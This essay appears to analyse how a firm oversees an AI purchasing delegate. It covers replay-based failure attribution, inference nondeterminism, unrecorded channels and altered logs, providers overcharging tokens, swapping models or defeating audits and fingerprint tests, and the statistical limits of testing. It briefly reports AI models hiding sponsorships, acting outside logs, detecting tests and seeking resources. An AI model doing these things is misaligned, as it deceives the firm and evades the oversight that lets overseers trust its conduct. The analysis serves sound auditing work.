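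Suppose the firm applies this to order 4,417 and counts a purchase from C as the bad outcome. Redrawing step 3 leads to C every time, because the comparison rules out B. Redrawing step 2 leads to C in 30 runs out of 100. Redrawing step 1 also leads to C in 30, but only because the delegate then writes a new comparison. If the firm looked only at the size of the effect, it would blame the request for quotes as much as the comparison. Under Shah's rule, the firm chooses the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 2.

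Some failures need two mistakes. The figures from one of Shah's synthetic tests of such a failure imply that each mistake has a probability of 0.3 when its step is redrawn. Redrawing both steps leaves a 0.09 chance of failure, so together they account for 0.91 of it. Redrawing the first step, and with it everything after it, also lowers the failure rate by 0.91, while redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.61, which counts part of the cause twice. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of keeping and redrawing the other steps. The exact value is 0.455 for each mistake. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. In another synthetic run, the software correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive.

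Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases with known answers and excluded real tools with side effects. A firm using it on purchases would need simulated suppliers, since it could not place the same order hundreds of times.

A cheaper approach is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step at fault. Shah put the best accuracy of such judges at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. More recent models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They named the right step in 43–52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25–39% of long runs (29 on average). With three other models, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, still found accuracy of only 15–18% when the judge read the whole transcript at once. Their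 method, which first maps how each step depends on earlier ones, reached 49–53%.

On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method reached 76–80%, while reading the whole transcript at once reached 68–72%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's labels come from inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed. This makes the correct answer certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent made itself. A firm could use such a judge to decide which steps to replay first, and rely on the replays for the answer.

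### Testing a correction against a recorded failure

Once the firm has found the fault, it can use the record to test a correction. In Chawla and Koul's "cut-point replay", the tester chooses which parts of a recorded run to reuse and which to rerun with new code. For example, the model's original request can come from the record while a corrected tool handles it live.

Chawla and Koul tried the replay test on six small incidents. In the first, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. In the others, an agent sent money in the wrong currency, read a dollar amount as a number of shares, emailed too wide an audience, paid into a substituted account, and deleted a production file. In the share incident, the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. For each incident, Chawla and Koul added a check to the tool, such as a cap on the amount.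 The replay test failed with the original tool and passed with the corrected one in all six cases. A test that took every step from the record, including the tool's response, gave the same result for both versions because it never ran the new code.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests caught 51. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details that the tests did not check. None of the 141 let the original harmful action through. However, the incidents are simple, and the study used simulated responses instead of a real model. The results show that a firm can test a check on a tool this way, but not how well the method works with a model whose responses vary.

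### Why a rerun may not repeat the original

A model's output varies partly by design, because the software usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token instead, but the output of hosted models still varies. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers when it is processed with more or fewer other requests.

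These differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a model's outputs for requests processed alone with its outputs for the same requests in changing batches. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest soon did too. For the purchasing delegate, the equivalent would be an order for which two suppliers are nearly tied.

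To measure how much current commercial models vary, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same 70 requests to each of 14 deployments, five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a given requirement. Twelve of the deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's own interface, changed its verdict on 6 of the 70 requests, and Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's, on 11. Opus 5.5 changed the passages it cited as evidence on 23, so its reasons varied more than its verdicts. Eight of the deployments did not accept a temperature of 0, so some of this variation is ordinary sampling.

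A firm that runs the model itself can reproduce outputs much more reliably. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. Across 700 outputs, repeats of the same request always gave identical results. With that feature off and eight requests running at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests. Turning the feature on made the run take 18% longer.

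Other estimates of the performance loss range from almost none, in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), to 74% of throughput in some of Zhao and colleagues' tests. Giving every batch the same shape recovered much of that lost throughput. Exact reproduction also requires the same type of chip, software versions, number format and division of the model across chips, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026).

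Even these precautions may not be enough. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used systems in four configurations. All four produced mismatches on one test model, and one also produced mismatches on the other. They built their own system and mathematically proved parts of it correct, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

A run of many steps can also diverge because of its surroundings. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, replayed the first part of software-repair runs and let the same model continue at temperature 0. In the rebuilt surroundings, 99.99% of 11,702 replayed commands returned the same status code as in the original runs. Yet one model setup took a different action somewhere in more than 90% of the continuations, and another did so in about half. When a different model took over early in the run, its first action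 usually differed from the original. A firm therefore can't learn from a run's log what would have followed a different choice, because the later tool results were responses to the actions the delegate took.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs without calling a model. Only 42 matched the originals on every check. Most of the mismatches were differences in the wording of messages about expiring login tokens, and only four runs were known to end with different data. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised the number of matches to 68. But the checks missed some differences. Two rebuilds of one run that had passed every check gave the same reply to the same password reset request but stored different data, because the generator was at a different point in each.

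The log records what the delegate did, and repeated replays can estimate how often the delegate would do the same thing, so most of the firm's questions do not require an exact copy of the original run. Exact reproduction matters more when the firm wants to check that a particular model produced a particular output.

### Actions outside the log, unread logs and altered records

The log covers only the channels the firm records. In Chawla and Koul's system, a developer has to mark each call to be recorded, so an unmarked call leaves no entry, and the system does not capture tool calls that run in parallel. If the purchasing delegate can use an ordinary email account as well as the quote tool, it may make an agreement with a supplier by email, and the log will not show it. It is safer to give the delegate no password or connection that bypasses the recorded tools, because then it cannot act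 outside the log and the firm does not have to search for unrecorded actions.

A firm may also fail to read what it records. The rare checks that can keep a human buyer honest do not deter a delegate that has no wage to lose. If the delegate asks only one supplier on 200 of 10,000 orders and the firm reads one log in fifty, the firm will find about four of the 200, and the rest will go ahead. A program can count quote requests, but mistakes like the one at step 2 of order 4,417 are harder for it to find, and asking people to approve each order may not help. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone can approve an output without understanding any of it. Several coding agents ask users to approve commands that they cannot realistically assess in the time available.

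If the provider or the delegate can edit the log afterwards, the firm can no longer assume that an entry matches the action. It again needs other evidence, such as the suppliers' own records. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a ledger in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The sender and the receiver also sign each exchange, so neither can rewrite it alone. This added less than 0.02% to the running time in Zhou's tests. The ledger can show whether a signed entry has changed, but not whether the parties left an exchange out.

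Zhou also suggests rerunning recorded inputs to check that the stated model produced the outputs. This check is useful only if the model's own reruns resemble each other. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, reruns of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987 and reruns of Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. Outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114, so this measure could hardly distinguish Kimi from another provider's model.

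### Seeing an action and judging it

In Holmström's model, the agent may learn something, z, before acting, such as that the job is harder than expected. The right action then depends on z, which the principal does not see. The best pay rule has the same form as before, but the single term for the agent's effort becomes an average over all possible values of z. Each value is weighted by its probability and by a multiplier, μ(z), which measures how much the principal would gain if the agent worked harder in that case. Holmström noted that μ(z) can be positive for some values and negative for others, so the principal may want more effort in some cases and less in others, but must use one pay rule for all of them.

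Seeing the action would not solve this problem. Suppose the supplier with the lowest quote would deliver one order in ten late, a late delivery costs the firm $2,000, and the next-cheapest supplier charges $150 more. The firm can easily enforce a rule that the delegate must always take the lowest quote, but this rule costs it an average of $185 more per order than perfect judgement would. A delegate that judges each case, and is wrong one time in ten whether or not the cheapest supplier would be late, costs it only $32 more. The firm is better off letting the delegate judge, but then it cannot tell from the number of quote requests whether the delegate was right to send an order to the second-cheapest supplier.

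The firm is in a better position than Holmström's principal because its log usually contains z, the information the delegate received before acting. If a supplier wrote that it was moving its warehouse next week, the message is in the log. But the delegate may also rely on something it learned in training that isn't in any message, such as a supplier's reputation for delays. And whoever reads the supplier's message has to know enough about the trade to tell whether the move was a real risk.

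The delegate can state its reasons, but a plausible explanation may be of little use. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test. A study of felony sentencing in Virginia illustrates the need for this. Judges departed from the same risk score in racially patterned ways, but the system did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Researchers found the pattern only later, by analysing many cases together.

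The firm can test an AI delegate's stated reason by replaying the decision. Suppose the delegate records that it chose the second-cheapest supplier because of the warehouse move and would otherwise have taken the lowest quote. The firm can delete mention of the move from the recorded message and run the decision again 100 times. If the delegate still avoids the cheapest supplier, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it switches, the firm knows that the move drove the choice on this order, but not how the delegate would weigh similar news on other orders. Someone who knows the supplier still has to judge whether avoiding the move was worth $150.

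## Hidden actions of the companies behind the delegate

If the firm runs the model itself, its record of order 4,417 is complete. If a provider runs it, the log shows what the firm's software sent and received, but not what the provider did in between. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that several companies may shape a single agent. One trains the model, another hosts it and a third writes the software around it, and the user can't observe most of their choices. A host can add its own instructions to each request, such as one to favour a particular supplier, and the firm's log would show only the resulting purchases. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

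Unlike the delegate, the provider can gain by cutting its costs or raising its bill in ways the firm can't see, so the ordinary theory of hidden action applies to it.

### Charging for tokens the model did not generate

Most providers charge a fixed price per token. The firm receives text and a token count, but only the provider sees which tokens the model generated. Because a model's vocabulary contains both whole words and fragments, different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers a question with "Tangier, Morocco". The model generates four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The provider could report seven smaller tokens for the same text and charge 75% more.

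Their remedy is an audit by a trusted third party, who sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the number the provider reported. Call the difference E. The auditor also keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1. After each answer, the auditor replaces M with

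M × (1 + λE)

where λ is a small positive number that sets how strongly each answer counts. If M rises above 20, the auditor concludes that the provider is misreporting.

For an honest provider, E averages zero, so the score does not tend to rise. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever passes 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the audit lasts. For a provider that adds tokens, E is positive on average and the score tends to grow. Ignoring random variation, with λ at 0.07 and three extra tokens per answer, the score grows by 21% with each answer and passes 20 at the 16th. With one extra token per answer, it passes 20 at the 45th.

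Velasco and colleagues simulated providers serving three open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The audit caught the dishonest ones within about 70 answers, and none of 450 audits of honest providers raised a false alarm. An auditor can also apply it to old bills, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest once the audit begins.

To estimate the normal token count, the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but for a proprietary model the provider has to grant access or a regulator has to demand it. Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities, but not a customer such as a firm that buys bearings, obtain the source code of high-risk systems when other ways of checking them have proved insufficient.

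Even an auditor with this access can miss overcharging. Velasco and colleagues' proof of a bound on detection time assumes that the provider always misreports in the same way. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, let the provider vary its reports from answer to answer, so that errors in one direction hid larger errors in the other. This raised the total count by 50.85% over 1,000 answers without setting off the alarm.

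Two other audits, both of hidden reasoning, did worse. Hidden reasoning is the text a model writes before its answer, which many providers bill for but don't show. One audit checks whether the reasoning the provider submits is relevant to the answer, but not whether the model produced it. Hoque and colleagues inflated the count by 1,469% on average against this audit, which would turn a correct bill of $100 into about $1,569. The other audit uses a model trained on data from the provider to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer. By tampering with those data, they raised its predictions by an average of 247% on the answers they targeted.

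In all three audits, the provider controls the evidence. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a secure area of the provider's hardware could count the tokens and sign the total. That would be enough to verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to certify that the model generated the text, since a provider could otherwise have padding counted as reasoning. They did not build either measure.

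A customer can detect cruder overcharging by comparing the charge with the token count multiplied by the advertised price. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) did this for gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface. Most charged about the expected amount. The charge differed from the expected amount by 7.6% at one gateway and by 62.8% at another, although the second gateway's token counts were similar to those elsewhere.

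### Serving a cheaper model

A provider can also save money by running a cheaper model than the one the firm pays for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model on every request from "routing dilution", which replaces it on only some. Either can result from deceit, cost control or a configuration error. Dilution is harder to detect. If a gateway diverts one request in 20, a batch of 20 test requests has a 36% chance of never reaching the substitute.

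The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they send the requests. These services appeared in 187 academic papers. The study tested 24 combinations of reseller and model, drawn from three of the services, using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its answers. In 11 of them, the fingerprint did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

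A fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, of which model answered, and a low score could also come from a badly run service. These resellers are an extreme case, since individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The results show that substitution is likely happening in this market, but a firm can't use them to estimate how often a major provider does it.

Secretly substituting a weaker model could cost the purchasing firm much more than false token counts. If the delegate generates 3,000 tokens per order at $25 per million, 10,000 orders cost $750 in tokens, and a 50% overcharge adds $375. If the weaker model repeats the $150 mistake of order 4,417 on one extra order in fifty, the firm loses $30,000. The extra mistakes would appear in the log, but the firm might blame the model it thought it was using.

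### Making the right model write more

A provider can run the correct model, count its tokens accurately and still inflate the bill by making the model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open models, ranging from a hidden instruction to additional training. Each made the answers at least 10.2 times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. Reporting a finer division of the same text into tokens, as in the Tangier example, multiplied the count by only 1.3 to 1.5.

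The firm would have the long answers in its log but would not know how long they should have been. Chen and colleagues found that a model already pushed to write more responds weakly to a further push, because its probability of stopping has already fallen. Their audit sends each question twice, once with and once without a request for a longer answer. A question scores 2 points if the request does not lengthen the answer, 1 if it lengthens it by up to about 60%, and 0 if it lengthens it by more. The auditor asks 20 questions and reports a problem if the three highest scores total at least 3.

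The provider may lengthen only some of its answers. Averaged over every possible share of affected requests, the audit flagged the provider 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% with 50 questions. The false alarm rate averaged below 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model told only to be a helpful assistant. Chen and colleagues then audited 15 commercial services and flagged 7. They do not treat this as proof of manipulation, because they could not see how the services were set up. They had also calibrated the audit on open models, while the services offered GPT models, which may respond differently to a request for more detail.

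The firm can cap the length of each answer or its total spending. This limits the loss without showing whether the provider caused it.

### Paying the provider for results

Payment per token rewards providers for longer answers and cheaper models. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* considers paying the provider a share, α, of the result's value instead. The provider privately chooses the model and the number of tokens, x, that maximize its profit. The result is worth M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the maximum value the model can achieve and k determines how quickly the value approaches M as x increases.

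Suppose a cheap model can make an order worth up to $60 to the firm and costs the provider $6 per million tokens. A better model can make the order worth up to $80 and costs $32 per million. With either model, each 100,000 tokens closes about 63% of the remaining gap to the maximum. The provider will choose the better model only if it receives at least 38% of the order's value, which leaves the firm $44 per order. The firm keeps more, about $49, if it offers 10% and accepts the cheap model. If the firm could observe the model and the tokens and reimburse their cost, it would choose the better model and keep about $66. The provider's hidden action therefore costs the firm roughly $18 per order.

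Paying by results therefore removes the reason to pad answers, but the firm may not find it worthwhile to pay enough for the better model. The paper also simulated both sides with simple learning algorithms, using results from pairs of open models on mathematics and general questions. The algorithms settled on terms and choices close to the theoretical ones. However, test questions have known answers, whereas a firm would have to work out what each purchase was worth.

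### Whether the firm is testing the delegate it uses

Substitution also undermines the firm's tests. A replay or a counterfactual query is evidence about the deployed delegate only if the tested policy is the one that places the orders. The firm might test a model through its developer's own interface and then buy access through a gateway that serves something else. The provider might also replace the model a month after the tests.

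Even a small doubt about which model answered the replays greatly weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, the delegate picked the same supplier in nine of ten replays, which made bias about 43 million times as likely as a sound policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the replays reached another model that favours that supplier just as strongly. That model could then have produced the same nine choices even if the delegate is sound, so the replays can make bias only about 100 times as likely. Running more replays through the same channel would not raise this limit.

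Fingerprinting can reduce the doubt, but a determined provider can defeat some fingerprint tests. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) cheaply retrained small models to resemble larger ones. An imitation with 2 billion parameters passed one identity test 95% of the time, while the real model, with 7 billion, passed it 92% of the time. On a set of maths problems, the imitation scored 8.7% and the real model 49.6%.

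The same small model passed two other identity tests only 58.5% and 23.3% of the time, against 98.8% and 100% for the real one, so a firm should use several tests. Imitating a model from another developer was also much harder on the first test. Zhang, Li and Wang prove, in a simplified setting, that limited retraining can't make a weak model match a strong one on every input. Such retraining can still fool an auditor who asks a narrow range of questions or uses a simple classifier. They did not test this on the largest current models.

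A provider can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. In the same experiments, this tactic passed the first identity test 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. The firm should therefore send its tests through the same account and interface as its orders, make them look like orders, and spread them over the period when the delegate is buying.

Other kinds of evidence do not depend on how the answers read.

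| Evidence of the model's identity | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the answers | The answers resemble those of the named model | A weaker model can pass after retraining |
| Rerun by an outside party | The named model produces matching answers to the same requests | The outside party needs the weights, and reruns must be closely reproducible |
| Signed statement from secure hardware | Which model processed a particular request | The firm has to trust the hardware's maker |
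| Cryptographic proof | The answer came from the stated computation | The proof may take a great deal of extra computing |
| Running the model in-house | The firm knows which weights it loaded | The developer must make the weights available |

The firm needs this evidence for real orders as well as tests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that passing a check during one period does not show that a service will keep using the same model.

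### The developer's care

A firm can know which model it is using without knowing how carefully the developer made it. The developer chooses the training data and decides which faults to look for, how long to look, and when the model is fit for release. The purchasing delegate's rule favouring one supplier may exist because the developer skipped a test that would have found it. The rule is a hidden type to the firm, and it is partly the result of the developer's hidden action.

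The developer has a reason to test too little. Suppose another round of testing costs $1 million and would prevent a fault that costs customers $10 million. If the developer expects to lose only 5% of that amount, or $500,000, in cancelled contracts, it comes out $500,000 ahead by skipping the tests. A developer may also want the model to err in a particular direction. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which treats the designer of a prediction algorithm as an agent and its regulator as the principal, mentions lenders that understate credit risk in their models so that they can borrow more.

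In Holmström's terms, the developer's care is the action and the model's behaviour is a noisy outcome, since a careful developer can release a faulty model and a careless one can release a sound model by luck. Records of the training data, the tests and the faults that staff found before release would be better evidence of care than the model's behaviour. The developer holds these records, and an outside auditor or regulator could examine them if it had access. A provider that only hosts the model may not have them, and the purchasing firm usually does not.

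Some legal scholars argue that secrecy about algorithms can hide shirking by developers, who often resist disclosure by saying that it would expose trade secrets or help people to game the system. These scholars treat those who build and deploy algorithms as agents of the public, because the public bears much of the harm from errors and can't tell which ones the builders could have avoided. Builders may then invest too little in accuracy, or concentrate on the errors that attract blame. Automation moves choices from the person who makes each decision to whoever designs the system. In Amazon's experimental software for screening CVs, the choice during development to train on past hiring decisions replaced many separate choices by managers, and the software put women at a disadvantage.

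On this argument, a regulator should not accept claims about secrecy at face value. A supplier could game a purchasing delegate if it learned that a certain phrase in a quote wins orders, but it couldn't change the delegate's training data. Disclosing how the developer chose those data would give the supplier little help, though a competing developer might learn something. The scholars propose that developers first publish the system's error profile, meaning what kinds of error it makes and whom they affect. This reveals little about how the system works. If the profile is lopsided, the developer should have to explain why and, if the explanation is inadequate, disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator.

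A firm could ask for something similar. Suppose its delegate fails to choose the best offer on 200 of 10,000 orders. If each of five suppliers benefits from about 40 of these mistakes, the delegate may just be imprecise. If one supplier benefits from 160, the developer should explain why. There may be an innocent reason, such as that supplier writing clearer quotes. But a rule that causes only two such mistakes a year would hardly change the profile, so the profile won't expose every lapse in the developer's care. A warranty that makes the developer pay for such faults would give it a reason to take care even where nobody can check.

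## What a finite number of tests shows about a policy

A firm that can't check how carefully the developer looked for faults can look for them itself by running the delegate on test orders. How much it learns depends on how many policies would pass the same tests.

### The number of possible policies

In the life insurance example, an applicant's type is one number, the chance of dying young, and a medical examination narrows it down considerably. The delegate's type is its whole policy, which has a separate set of probabilities for every situation. Suppose that only thirty yes-or-no features of an order matter, such as whether it is urgent, whether it exceeds $5,000 and whether the firm has bought the part before. These combine into 2^30 situations, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose also that in each situation the policy either always takes the best offer or always takes a slightly worse one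 from a favoured supplier. The number of possible policies is then 2 to the power of 1.07 billion, which has about 323 million digits. A thousand tests in different situations show what the policy does in those situations, but what it does in the others can't be deduced from the results.

Trained models usually treat similar orders alike, so a few hundred tests are a good guide to what the delegate normally does but a poor guide to exceptions. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry ten tonnes can be confident it will carry five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A rule that favours one supplier only when twelve particular features are all present would affect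 1 order in 4,096 if each feature independently appeared in half of all orders. Testing thousands of orders that share only eleven of the twelve would not reveal the rule.

### Dijkstra's remark

Edsger Dijkstra's remark that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" is well known among programmers. It appears in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra 1970), a report whose first version is dated August 1969. He made the same point more briefly at a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969.

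In the *Notes*, the remark follows from an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but all of them need to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones users will ask for. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample of the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the structure of the mechanism. He repeated the remark in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), and offered proof as the alternative.

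His remark concerns the claim that a program has no bugs. A firm can often manage with a claim about how often a fault will affect its orders, and a finite number of tests can support that weaker claim.

### The bound from clean tests

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of the firm's orders, and the firm tests the delegate on n orders drawn at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability

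(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The firm can find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, by setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%. With 10,000 orders a year, the firm can't rule out 30 bad ones.

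The table applies this to the purchasing delegate. The last column gives the chance that the tests would miss the delegate's actual fault, the rule that favours one supplier on 1 order in 5,000.

| Clean tests | Highest fault rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Bad orders a year at that rate | Chance of missing a fault on 1 order in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 82% |
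| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 | 14% |
| 15,000 | 0.020% | 2 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.3 | about 2 in a billion |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the firm needs about 15,000 tests, equal to a year and a half of orders. At the earlier figures of 3,000 tokens per order and $25 per million tokens, the tests would cost about $1,100. If each bad order costs the firm $150, as order 4,417 did, the fault costs $300 a year. The firm might reasonably decide not to look for it, but the developer has much more reason to, because its model may place orders for thousands of firms.

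The 95% describes how often the method would give a correct limit, not the probability that the fault rate is below the limit in this case. That probability also depends on what the firm believed before testing. Suppose the firm thought there was a 50% chance that the delegate had a fault affecting 1 order in 5,000, and a 50% chance that it had no fault. The delegate would pass all 1,000 tests with 82% probability if it had the fault and with certainty if it didn't, so after a clean record the firm should lower its probability of a fault from 50% to 45%.

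Littlewood and Strigini worked out the same kind of inference for a program that has run without failure for some time. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again without failure. After 1,000 clean orders, by their formula, the chance of a further 10,000 without a fault is only about 9%. An observer can be more confident only by starting with strong grounds for confidence, and the developer's record provides only limited grounds. If nine earlier models from the same developer were sound, and nothing else is known, their formula gives a chance of 10 in 11 that the next one is sound too. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in whatever matters.

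### Tests that find something

A delegate will rarely pass 1,000 tests without a mistake. One failure in 1,000 raises the limit from 30 bad orders a year to about 47. If the firm then rewrites the delegate's instructions to correct the fault, it changes the policy, so the earlier tests no longer strictly apply. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the corrected program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

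A firm may worry only about kinds of failure it has not yet seen, since it can add a check for each kind it knows about. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind, such as an animal of a species a naturalist has not yet seen. The estimate is the share of observations so far whose kind has been seen exactly once. If 1,000 test orders produce 25 failures, four of them of kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next order fails in a new way is about 4 in 1,000.

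A firm that recalculates after every test and stops when it likes the answer will tend to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper limit that holds after every test simultaneously, with a chosen confidence, so the firm may stop whenever it wants. On real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than one based on Good's estimate, even when the latter was not adjusted for repeated looks. They also extend the method to test tasks drawn from a different mix than real use, and to automatic judges that reduce the number of outputs a person has to label. The method still needs a reliable way to tell that an output is a failure and that it is of a new kind.

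### Three assumptions behind the numbers

**The tests are independent draws.** If the firm makes 1,000 test orders by slightly rewording 50 real ones, and the delegate treats all versions of an order alike, the firm has in effect run only 50 tests. The limit is then 5.8%, or about 580 bad orders a year. Replaying one order 1,000 times gives a good estimate of how the delegate handles that order but almost no information about how it handles others.

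Predicting a delegate's performance from tests assumes that the tests resemble the orders it will handle. A random sample of last year's purchases contains none of the products the firm will first buy next year. If the features that set off the fault become ten times as common, two bad orders a year become twenty. Littlewood and Strigini write that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one setting into a figure for another. The assumption also fails if someone has hidden a fault behind a trigger, or if the model detects that it is being tested. Later sections cover both cases.

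*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers often start the agent from a prepared position at each stage and run it a few times. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. Then, with 97.5% confidence, it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

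Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was from the prepared positions. The tests do not check this assumption, and it fails in one of the paper's examples. There, in 1 run in 100, some lasting condition, such as a note in the agent's memory, makes the agent succeed at every step. Tests of two separate steps would show a success rate of 1% at each, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, when the real chance is 1 in 100.

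**These figures assume that the firm recognises a fault when it sees one.** If a checker notices only half of the bad orders, 1,000 clean tests leave room for 60 bad orders a year instead of 30. The delegate's fault is easy to overlook because a single bad order looks like an ordinary slip. Suppose the delegate also fails to choose the best offer on 2% of orders for unrelated reasons. In 15,000 tests the firm would find about 300 mistakes, of which the rule caused three. It could identify those three by replaying each mistake with the suppliers' names swapped and looking for cases where the choice follows the name. Twenty replays of each mistake would take 6,000 more runs and cost about $450. But the firm would have to think of swapping the names, and the check would miss a fault that depended on the delivery date.

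### What engineers concluded about very rare failures

Critical systems on civil aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from the same formula as the bound from clean tests. They calculated that, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

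They also considered finding and fixing bugs until a trend line predicts that the program is reliable enough. In data from one experimental program, removing six bugs lowered the failure rate per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, reaching the reliability that aircraft need would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

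A purchasing delegate is much easier to test than a flight controller. Butler and Finelli noted that testing can be accelerated for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly, even at very low failure rates. In their example, testing takes over a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. The delegate handles about one order an hour and can run in many copies at once. A 99% chance of a whole year without a bad order requires a fault rate of about one in a million, and therefore some 3 million clean tests. A hundred copies taking a minute per order could finish these in three weeks, for about $225,000 in tokens.

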